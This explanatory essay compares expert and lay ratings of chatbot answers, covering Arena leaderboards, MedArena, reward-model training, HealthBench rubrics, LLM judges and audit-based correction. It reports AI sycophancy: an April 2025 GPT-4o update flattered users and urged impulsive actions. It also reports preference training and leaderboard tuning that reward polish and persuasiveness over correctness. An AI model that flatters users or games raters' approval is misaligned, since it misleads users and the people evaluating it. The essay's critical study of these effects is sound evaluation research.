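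The lay majority in the study by Chi and colleagues caught 60% of the endorsements that both experts had marked, but with only about three ratings per reply, we can't tell whether more voters would have caught more. If three people voted on each reply and every endorsement was equally easy to notice, each person had about a 57% chance of catching any one of them. A majority vote of eleven people would then catch about 68%, and one of 101 people about 91%. But if nearly everyone noticed 18 of the 30 endorsements and hardly anyone noticed the other 12, the figure would stay at 60% however many people voted.

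## What happens when AI systems are ranked or trained on user ratings?

Arena (2026), a public website that ranks chatbots by users' choices between them, had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 AI models by 22 November 2026. With so many votes, chance errors are tiny, but any preference that most voters share still affects the ranking. Developers also train chatbots on ratings like these, so a shared preference can change what a chatbot writes as well as where it ranks.

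### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into a score for each model. If *d* is model A's score minus model B's, then on the scale that Arena borrowed from chess ratings

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their direct comparisons, but the gaps at the top of the ranking are much smaller. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than Gemini 4 Argon, so users should prefer it to Argon in about 51% of comparisons. The model in fifteenth place, with 1,493 points, should still beat the leader about 45% of the time. A slight preference for one way of writing could easily decide which model comes first.

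The site has tried to correct for some of these preferences. LMSYS (2024), the research group that launched it as Chatbot Arena, added style to the calculation, so that the formula predicts each vote from the difference between the two models and from differences in their answers' length and number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, winning 50% of the time when their answers are about equally long and 70% when A's answer is longer. A calculation that controls for length attributes A's lead to length and rates the two models as equal. The site, later called LMArena, reported that its ranking changed after it controlled for length and formatting. A later version, called Sentiment Control, also counts emojis and grades how positive or negative each answer sounds.

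This adjustment can remove too much. A reply about fever that includes the warning about young babies is longer because of it, so if parents who know about the danger vote for that reply, the adjustment may attribute some of their votes to length. It can also remove too little, because it only covers the features it measures. An answer that sounds confident without extra headings or emojis keeps any advantage that confidence brings.

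Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two other irrelevant influences on votes from ongoing chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both. In August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently for chatbots that search the web, and it returned to the unadjusted ranking for those chatbots while it studied why.

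Correcting for style cannot show whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking that accounts for both factual accuracy and users' preferences.

### Hard questions are not expert voters

Specialised questions have little effect on the general ranking, because most people ask about other things. In November 2025 the site introduced a ranking based only on "expert" prompts, which made up 5.5% of all prompts. If a model gained 100 points on those prompts and none elsewhere, its general score would rise by about five or six points.

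LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general ranking with the ranking for expert prompts, using data from 1 December 2025 with the adjustment for style. In the general ranking, Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460, so users liked them almost equally. On expert prompts, Grok 4.1 scored 1,440 and Opus 4.5 scored 1,545. At those scores, users would choose Opus 4.5 over Grok 4.1 about 65% of the time.

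LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but it selects these prompts for their depth of reasoning and specificity, without checking who wrote them. Arena's help pages describe the prompts as the work of "expert contributors", a stronger claim than the changelog makes. A student can paste in a postgraduate physics exam question and vote on two answers that they can't judge. A cardiologist's expertise also makes no difference to their vote when they ask for a cake recipe.

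The expert ranking therefore changes the questions and probably also the mix of voters. Opus 4.5 may have gained because it answers hard questions better, even if the voters were no more discerning than usual. The results for "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fit this explanation. Across 139 models, the median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than in general, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. But more discerning voters could have produced the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show lay people and specialists the same pairs of answers to hard questions.

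A company can also find out who is voting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard. Scale Labs, part of the same company, has sorted its users into 12 professions by the latest job title on their résumés. Job titles identify voters better than the difficulty of their questions does, although a lawyer may well be asking a medical question.

### What clinicians vote for

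*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a leaderboard that admits only clinicians. Those in the United States sign in with a verified professional account or a national provider number, while those elsewhere submit credentials that the site does not verify. Between March and 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians asked their own medical questions and cast 1,571 votes on answers from 12 models.

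Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and GPT-4o ranked near the top on MedArena. The paper's text also places Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top three, but its ranking tables omit it, presumably because it had too few votes. Five of the other models had enough votes on MedArena and also appear in Arena's general ranking.

| Model | MedArena rating, adjusted for style | 95% interval | Place in Arena's general ranking, November 2026 |
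|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,023 | 971 to 1,077 | 217 |
| o3-mini | 1,022 | 986 to 1,067 | 231 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 995 | 942 to 1,049 | 274 |
| o1 | 994 | 943 to 1,053 | 168 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 932 | 869 to 997 | 204 or 239 |

The clinicians' order looks quite different from Arena's, with o1 fourth of the five instead of first, but the MedArena intervals overlap so much that the clinicians' true order could be the same as Arena's. Arena also lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 35 places apart, and MedArena does not specify which one it used. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the clinicians asked about medicine and Arena's users ask about everything.

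The clinicians also favoured answers with more bold text and fewer lists. Wu and colleagues conclude that style did not significantly affect the rankings, because ratings with and without an adjustment for style had a correlation of 0.96. Yet the adjustment lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 46 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 50, which narrowed the gap between them from 257 points to 161. More than a third of the original gap was therefore associated with formatting and length.

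Only 153 votes came with a written reason. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. The clinicians may have cared just as much about accuracy, since a doctor who reads two correct answers has to choose between them on other grounds. Some clinicians used their expertise to spot errors. One noticed that a model had cited a reference that did not exist, and another noticed that both models had misread an image of brain tissue, one of them as liver.

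Clinicians can also rush their judgements. On MedArena, they spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair of answers, but the median was 55 seconds. The median length was 4,386 characters for the answers they preferred and 3,804 for the others. Together that is about 1,300 words, or roughly five minutes of reading. Some clinicians may have started reading while the text was still appearing, but many probably skimmed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive wrong answer could win too many votes. They had no separate check on accuracy, so MedArena measures which answers clinicians prefer, not how often they pick the more accurate one.

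### How a preference becomes a habit

In training, developers use choices like these to change the chatbot itself. Suppose a company shows parents many pairs of replies about fever and asks which reply in each pair is better. It then trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each reply a number *r*, and training adjusts these numbers until they fit the parents' choices as well as possible under the formula

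probability that parents prefer reply A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r* of A − *r* of B)))

This is the leaderboard formula on a different scale, applied to single answers instead of whole models. Once the reward model has been trained to predict which replies parents like, it can score replies that no parent has read.

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. If most parents prefer the reply without the warning because it is shorter and calmer, the reward model will learn to score such replies higher, and the chatbot will learn to leave the warning out, even if no one at the company intends this. Preference training can also make a system's wrong answers more convincing to raters who have little time to check them.

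Companies usually consider more than users' choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several qualities that the company rewards in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each quality affects how the model behaves.

### The best of sixteen answers

The earlier model of a rating can show how strong the effect might be. In that model, lay raters give surface polish a weight of 0.8 and correctness a weight of 0.3, while an expert gives polish 0.3 and correctness 0.9. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question, and a developer keeps the one with the highest rating. This is simpler than real training, but it shifts the chatbot's answers in the same direction.

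If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected gain in correctness is that number multiplied by the correlation between ratings and correctness. For the average of a very large lay crowd, the correlation is 0.35, so

gain in correctness = 0.35 × 1.77 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

The lay raters' combined ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with polish, so the answer they rate highest is about 1.7 standard deviations more polished than a typical answer. A single expert's pick is about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer in correctness and 0.5 better in polish. In this case, choosing by lay ratings improves the answers, but mostly in polish.

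That result assumes that polish and correctness are unrelated. The table shows the gain in correctness, in standard deviations, when they are positively or negatively correlated.

| Correlation between polish and correctness | One lay rater picks | Large lay average picks | One expert picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 1.48 |
| −0.5 | −0.14 | −0.25 | 1.41 |

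When well-written answers also tend to be correct, the crowd picks nearly as well as the expert. But if the correlation between polish and correctness is −0.5, the crowd picks answers that are less correct than average, because it favours polish much more than correctness. With these weights, this happens whenever the correlation is below −0.3 / 0.8, or −0.375. Adding more lay raters then makes the picks even worse, because the average rating reflects their shared taste more closely than any one rater's does.

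For some questions, users may rate worse answers higher. The lawyer who warned that the tenant had "a hard argument to make" gave a less reassuring answer because the case was weak. A reply that leaves out exceptions and doubts is also easier to read. How often this happens in real answers would have to be measured.

In the bottom row, the crowd rates the chosen answers about 1.2 points higher on average than typical answers, on the model's scale, even though the chosen answers are less correct. A developer who checked the result with the same kind of raters would see what looked like a clear success.

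Leaderboards can reward this sort of selection. Frick et al., in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained a router, a program that sends each question to the model whose answer people will probably prefer. It reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025 without improving any of the models behind it. Users may have gained a lot if, for instance, the router sent mathematics questions to a model that was good at mathematics. It may also have learned which model's style people liked, and we can't tell from its rank which mattered more.

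Meta went further and entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about LLMs, quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also quotes an interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the version Meta released had no such tuning, "so it's further down". Voters had therefore been impressed by a different model from the one the public could use.

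### When ChatGPT became too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the shift worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

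Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

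OpenAI released an update because its users liked it, despite a few testers' unfavourable impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call". It now says it will block releases because of such impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

This fits the bottom row of the table quite well. OpenAI used users' approval in training and then took it as evidence that the training had worked. But the episode is weaker evidence than it might seem, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from the A/B test. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed or how strongly users preferred the new version.

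The testers were experienced designers of AI models who knew how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave, but they were not therapists who could judge its effect on someone in distress. This is also a single case, and it became famous because the testers were right. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that models often seem odd during development and that it is very hard to pin down what is wrong with them. If testers often have a bad feeling about updates that turn out to be fine, acting on every such feeling would block many good updates. OpenAI does not report how often that happens, so we don't know how reliably the testers recognise good updates.

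The episode also does not establish that users rate flattery higher in general. A controlled test would give people replies to their own questions that differ only in whether they flatter. The study of emotional support by Chi and colleagues came fairly close, and found no clear preference for replies that took the user's side more often. But its readers were judging replies to strangers, and people are less easily swayed when a chatbot praises someone else.

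The timing of a rating may matter as much as the rater's taste. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update, blamed "short-term feedback" and said the company had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), reproduces the wording. Someone may enjoy praise at first and find it hollow a few days later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

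An average can also hide rare but serious failures. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand received a reply that encouraged something dangerous, that would be 500,000 people, but the problem would barely show up in a test on a small sample.

Users did notice the problem, though. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release before it concluded that the model was misbehaving. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, may therefore also have helped OpenAI detect it.

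### The case for asking users

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Users are usually the best judges of whether a chatbot gave them what they wanted. A correct answer about fever fails if a frightened parent gives up on it halfway, and a panel of doctors judging the answer might never find that out.

User ratings also reflect real use, most of which a fixed set of exam questions misses. Only about a third of the clinicians' questions on MedArena resembled the factual recall questions in standard medical tests of AI. The others included requests to explain a condition to a patient or draft an appeal to an insurance company. About a fifth of the conversations had more than one exchange.

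Ratings from users are also plentiful. Arena has collected more than nine million votes since it began, while MedArena's clinicians took about eight months to cast 1,571. That was too few to reliably tell most of the models apart, let alone rank them within a specialty. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a chatbot every week can't collect enough clinician votes in time.

How far this defence holds depends on the question. When someone asks for a birthday poem, their satisfaction is nearly all there is to measure. But advice on whether to take a baby to hospital also has to be correct, and the person who asked may never learn whether it was.

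A thumbs-down can still be useful to developers, and it may be more informative than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When Shekar and colleagues tested medical answers, lay people rejected 13% of the inaccurate ones and 5% of the accurate ones. If those rates held for all of GPT-3's answers, 44% of which were low in accuracy, about 67% of the rejected answers would be inaccurate. About 42% of the approved answers would also be inaccurate, close to the 44% overall, so developers could infer almost nothing about accuracy from approval.

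## How can expert and lay judgement be combined?

Experts judge some qualities of an answer better and lay people judge others better, so a sensible rule is to give each criterion to the people who can observe whether an answer meets it. For the reply about a child's fever, the work might be divided like this.

| Question about the reply | Who judges it | How they judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts right, such as the 38°C limit for a baby under three months? | Clinicians | Check each claim against current guidance |
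| Does it leave out anything that would change what the parent should do? | Clinicians | List what a safe reply needs before reading it |
| Does the parent understand it? | Parents | Say what they would do for a ten-week-old at 38.5°C |
| Can the parent act on it? | Parents | Name anything that would stop them |
| Did the parent feel supported? | Parents who asked the question themselves | Rate the reply at once and again a few days later |

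The clinicians write their list before reading the reply, because the reply could influence what they include, as happened with the dietitians who took criteria from the answers they were judging.

Averaging expert and lay scores can favour an unsafe reply. Suppose clinicians give a reply that omits a safety warning 2 out of 5 and parents give it 5, while a complete but dense reply gets 4 from clinicians and 2 from parents. The averages are 3.5 and 3, so the unsafe reply ranks higher. It is safer to reject any reply that fails on safety, then use the parents' ratings to choose among the rest. If only the dense reply is left, the parents' low rating shows that it needs rewriting.

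### Writing the expertise down

Clinicians can't read every chatbot answer, but they can write down in advance what a good one should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does this with rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for scoring an answer. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, some synthetic and others from people trying to expose weaknesses in AI models.

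Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used these rubrics to test the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. One criterion they quote gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes off 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is

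score = points for the criteria that the answer meets / total of all the positive points

Here is how a made-up rubric would score the two fever replies.

| Criterion | Points | Reply without the warning | Reply with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months at 38°C or more needs urgent care | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Asks how old the child is | +6 | Not met | Not met |
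| Says to watch for dehydration | +4 | Met | Met |
| Suggests aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **4 / 20 = 20%** | **14 / 20 = 70%** |

A parent might rate these replies equally, but their rubric scores differ by 50 points. If the first reply also suggested aspirin, its score would fall to −20%.

In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' using a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met",

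F1 = 2 × (both say met) / (2 × (both say met) + (only one says met))

Macro-F1 averages this figure with the equivalent one for "not met". It is useful because physicians judged the criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that passed everything would agree with 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Guessing "met" at random 77% of the time would give about 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

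Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of the verdicts, it scored 0.707 against physicians, higher than the 0.681 that physicians scored against one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which describes a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports the opposite from a smaller comparison of 52 cases. LLM graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against one another.

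GPT-4.1 grades HealthBench responses about as well as another physician, but this is not a high standard. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases, compared with about 35% expected by chance, which implies a kappa of roughly 0.36. Their verdicts also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, and this comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges those.

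### Errors that nobody put on the list

A grader using a rubric looks for what the rubric's writers expected. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an answer contains an error the writers did not expect. They took an LLM's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model add one error to each, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 kinds, such as a wrong dose or a missed danger sign. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

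The original and altered answers most often got the same score. With ties counted as half, the grader favoured the original in about 60% of pairs, close to lay people's result with the LLM explanations described earlier. In one example, the altered answer gave a dose a hundred times too high but scored no worse, because no criterion mentioned the dose. Physicians can predict some errors, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait, but they can't list every wrong number an answer might contain.

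General criteria do not make up for a lack of expert knowledge. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 graded 93.4% of Google's summaries as containing no factually incorrect information. For many questions, physicians had also named a particular harmful or inaccurate claim to avoid, and GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check. The same model did both checks, so the difference came from telling it what to look for.

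Rubrics are better at revealing omissions. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness. The low completeness score may be partly due to the summaries' length, since the physicians wrote the rubrics for somewhat longer chatbot answers.

The choice of criteria also affects who does well. OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional (2026) has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product scored 59.0, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4, the model it runs on, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI built the test and entered its own models. Farrow and colleagues' questions averaged only about two criteria each, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so a doctor who missed one could lose half the marks. The doctors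 may have left out something important, or the rubrics may have required points that a competent doctor would reasonably omit.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test, criticises HealthBench for not clearly explaining why some criteria should count for more than others. Its own criteria come from medical guidelines, which makes them easier to trace, but a guideline won't show whether a frightened parent can follow the answer. The Chinese test *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. This rules out very thin answers, but an answer could meet ten criteria and still omit the most important one.

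*ExecRubrics* (2026) lists ProfBench and PRBench as tests with expert-written rubrics in professional fields other than medicine. It also warns that people interpret vague criteria differently, which is a reason to write a criterion such as "names the 38°C limit" instead of "gives adequate safety advice".

### LLM judges without a rubric

An even cheaper method is to ask an LLM which of two answers is better without giving it any expert criteria. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared such a judge with experts. They wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field. GPT-4 chose between the same pairs of answers, once with ordinary instructions and once with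 a prompt telling it to act as an expert. Ten lay people per field also took part.

| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than that, and with the lay people much more often. A developer who used GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for dietitians would therefore get judgements closer to those of lay people.

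The figures are less certain than they look. GPT-4's agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 requests. If so, having GPT-4 act as an expert changed the result on only one request per field. Coin tosses would match the psychologists on 15 or more of 25 requests about one time in five. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between lay people and experts (*p* < 0.0001), but their test seems to count every person's choice separately, even though ten people judged the same requests. A rough test that treats the study as 50 requests gives a *p* value of about 0.05.

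The participants' explanations help show why the experts and GPT-4 disagreed. The experts objected to wrong or harmful advice, while GPT-4 often overlooked the problem. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told the person what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts often wanted something short that would not overwhelm a client. The experts added their own knowledge in their explanations, whereas GPT-4 mostly repeated what was in the request or the answers.

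Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sided with lay people because companies train LLMs largely on lay preferences. That is plausible, but they did not test it. GPT-4 and the lay people may both have liked detail. GPT-4 is also an old model, and more recent LLMs given detailed guidance agreed fairly well with trained raters on most aspects of empathy.

One recommendation is to use LLM judges to eliminate the worst of many models and have experts compare the best. This saves experts time where the differences are obvious. It would fail if the judge rejected a good model for being brief, so the experts should also check a few of the rejected models.

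### What to check first

Before an LLM judge replaces an expert, researchers need to compare the two on the same answers and criteria, using the kind of questions it will later grade. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a fairly careful comparison. Three senior physicians who had not written the criteria marked answers to 159 questions without seeing one another's verdicts or the automatic grader's. The researchers then compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. This shows how well an expert does the same task, which is the fairest standard for the grader.

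Their rule for accepting the grader is weaker. The grader passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes their average. A smaller study produces a wider interval, which can make passing easier. A stricter rule would set a minimum in advance and require the whole interval to lie above it.

An average agreement figure also does not show whether a judge scores answers too high or too low. A judge that gives every chatbot 5 extra points does not change their order, but one that gives 5 extra points to a single chatbot may put it first. *JHealthBench-L* therefore measured whether each of nine possible graders scored answers too high or too low. When the grader and a chatbot came from the same company, it also reported that chatbot's rank under a different grader. HealthBench needs this check too, because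 an OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's chatbots and those of other companies.

Even a good grader can be unreliable on a single answer. In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on about three-quarters of the criteria, but their scores still differed by an average of 0.235 per case, where 1 is full marks. Such differences matter less when averaging scores over thousands of answers than when making a decision about one.

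Farrow and colleagues' method is a useful final test. Researchers can plant errors that experts consider serious and check whether the judge lowers the score. If it doesn't, good agreement on ordinary answers gives little reason to trust the judge.

### Correcting cheap ratings with an audit

Experts can also correct lay ratings without replacing them. Suppose lay raters pass 80% of 1,000 answers from a chatbot. To find out how generous they are, a company picks another 100 of the chatbot's answers at random and has both lay raters and experts judge them. The lay raters pass 81 and the experts pass 62. The lay raters are therefore too generous by about 19 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

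0.80 − (0.81 − 0.62) = 0.61

So about 61% of the chatbot's answers would satisfy the experts. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). The "predictions" are the cheap ratings, from either lay people or an LLM.

The corrected figure is right on average however biased the cheap ratings are, but it may not be precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for its variance. In simpler notation,

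variance = *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (*d* − *b*²) / *m*

Here *p* is the share of the *n* answers that the cheap raters pass, *m* is the size of the audit, *d* is the share of audited answers on which the cheap raters and experts disagree, and *b* is the difference between their pass rates. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

Suppose the lay raters and experts disagree on 25 of the 100 audited answers. The lay raters passed 22 that the experts failed, and failed 3 that the experts passed, which accounts for the difference of 19. Then

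variance = 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + (0.25 − 0.19²) / 100 ≈ 0.0023

The standard error is about 4.8 percentage points. The experts' 100 verdicts alone would give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 1,000 lay ratings add almost no precision. Even a million lay ratings would only reduce the standard error to 4.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the disagreements in the audit.

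Now suppose an LLM judge passes 65% of the 1,000 answers and 66 of the 100, and disagrees with the experts on only 8 of those 100. The corrected estimate is again 61%, but the standard error falls to about 3.2 points.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lay ratings, uncorrected | 80% | 1.3 | 78% to 82% |
| 100 expert ratings alone | 62% | 4.9 | 52% to 72% |
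| Lay ratings corrected by the audit | 61% | 4.8 | 52% to 70% |
| LLM judge corrected by the audit | 61% | 3.2 | 55% to 67% |

The company would need about 230 expert ratings instead of 100 to reach 3.2 points without the judge. The uncorrected lay ratings give the narrowest interval, but their estimate is wrong. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example of the same problem, in which 5,000 automatic ratings produce a narrow interval around an accuracy of about 70% when the true figure is 73.3%.

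Giving the lay ratings less weight can make them a little more useful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies these ratings by a number λ in both the main sample and the audit. The estimate stays right on average for any λ fixed in advance, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the audit alone. With λ at 0.5, the estimate from the lay ratings is 61.5%, and its standard error falls from 4.8 to about 4.4 points.

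The company has to choose the answers it audits at random. If it audits only those that drew complaints, the lay raters may look more or less generous than they are. Each chatbot also needs its own audit, since lay raters may give more undeserved passes to a more fluent one. The correction applies only to the overall pass rate. It shows that undeserved passes outnumber undeserved fails by about 19 in every 100 answers, but it doesn't show which answers passed undeservedly, so it doesn't help a parent who reads one of them.

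### Can lay raters be helped to see more?

A rubric written by experts might let lay people do some of the experts' work. A parent who has never heard of the danger to young babies can still check whether a reply says that a feverish two-month-old needs urgent care. But in the studies of rubrics described above, LLMs or physicians applied them, so how well lay people would do is unknown. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. When crowdworkers had a list of errors to look for, their overall scores followed the errors more closely, but they still found few of the factual errors.

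Another approach is to mark doubtful claims for the rater. Farrow and colleagues tried an automatic fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support. They ran it on 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the rubrics. It picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall.

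It also marked at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these warnings may have been correct. But people who see warnings on more than half of ordinary answers may learn to ignore the warnings or start rejecting good answers. A test with lay raters would therefore have to include plenty of good answers.

A written critique can mislead people who would otherwise have been right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two such cases. In one, raters judged which of two replies a user had preferred. All three who worked alone chose correctly. Another three saw an AI's comments, including a complaint that the preferred reply's closing questions about a film seemed out of place, and all three chose the other reply. In the second case, the raters with help were again all wrong, though less confident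 than those without it. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

They do show a cost that averaging can't remove, because people who read the same bad critique are likely to make the same mistake.

AI help may also be least reliable where raters need it most. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI fact-checked sentences, and people rated the ones it was less confident about. The AI did worse than the people on these sentences, so its verdict could easily have misled them. The researchers thought its search results and quotations from websites might still be useful. This is a good reason to show raters the evidence and let them reach their own verdict, although in the earlier fact-checking study, retrieved evidence also left people fairly confident when they were wrong.

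All of these aids still need experts. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, or roughly 180 for each physician who helped to build it. Developers can reuse the criteria to test any number of chatbots, so physicians don't have to repeat the work for each one. But a rubric fits only the question it was written for, so a parent who asks a chatbot a new question has no rubric for judging the reply.

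### What people do with the answer

Expert and lay ratings are both opinions about an answer, and researchers can check them against what people do after reading it. For the fever replies, they could randomly assign parents to read either the complete or the incomplete version, then ask what they would do for a ten-week-old baby at 38.5°C. If 50% of parents would seek urgent care after reading the incomplete reply and 70% after the complete one, a trial with about 95 parents in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

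Actual harm is much harder to study. If one baby in 500 came to serious harm after the incomplete reply and one in 1,000 after the complete one, the same trial would need about 23,500 families in each group. Withholding the warning from real parents would also be unethical. Asking people what they would do in described cases is a compromise, since they may act differently when their own child is ill.

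Studies covered earlier show how outcomes can correct both expert and lay ratings. Given a full description of a medical problem, LLMs named relevant conditions often enough to impress a doctor, but people using the LLMs were much worse at naming them. People also rated an AI financial adviser highly for understanding their needs when it had mostly misunderstood them, and they seem to have made worse choices as a result.

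When an AI system carries out a task itself, a program can check some of the results. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a set of 100 cases in which AI systems work with patients' electronic records. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, some of which test whether the system left the record in the right state. A system succeeds at a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per case, a system that passed each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 71% of the cases.

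Judging outcomes still requires expertise, because someone has to decide that urgent care was the right choice or what the record should contain. But outcomes can show which ratings are worth collecting. If parents make better decisions after reading replies that clinicians rate highly, the clinicians' ratings are useful. If parents' own ratings of clarity predict those decisions equally well, a company can collect them much more cheaply. A rating that doesn't predict what people do may still be a useful record of how they felt, but it is a poor basis for deciding which medical advice they get.
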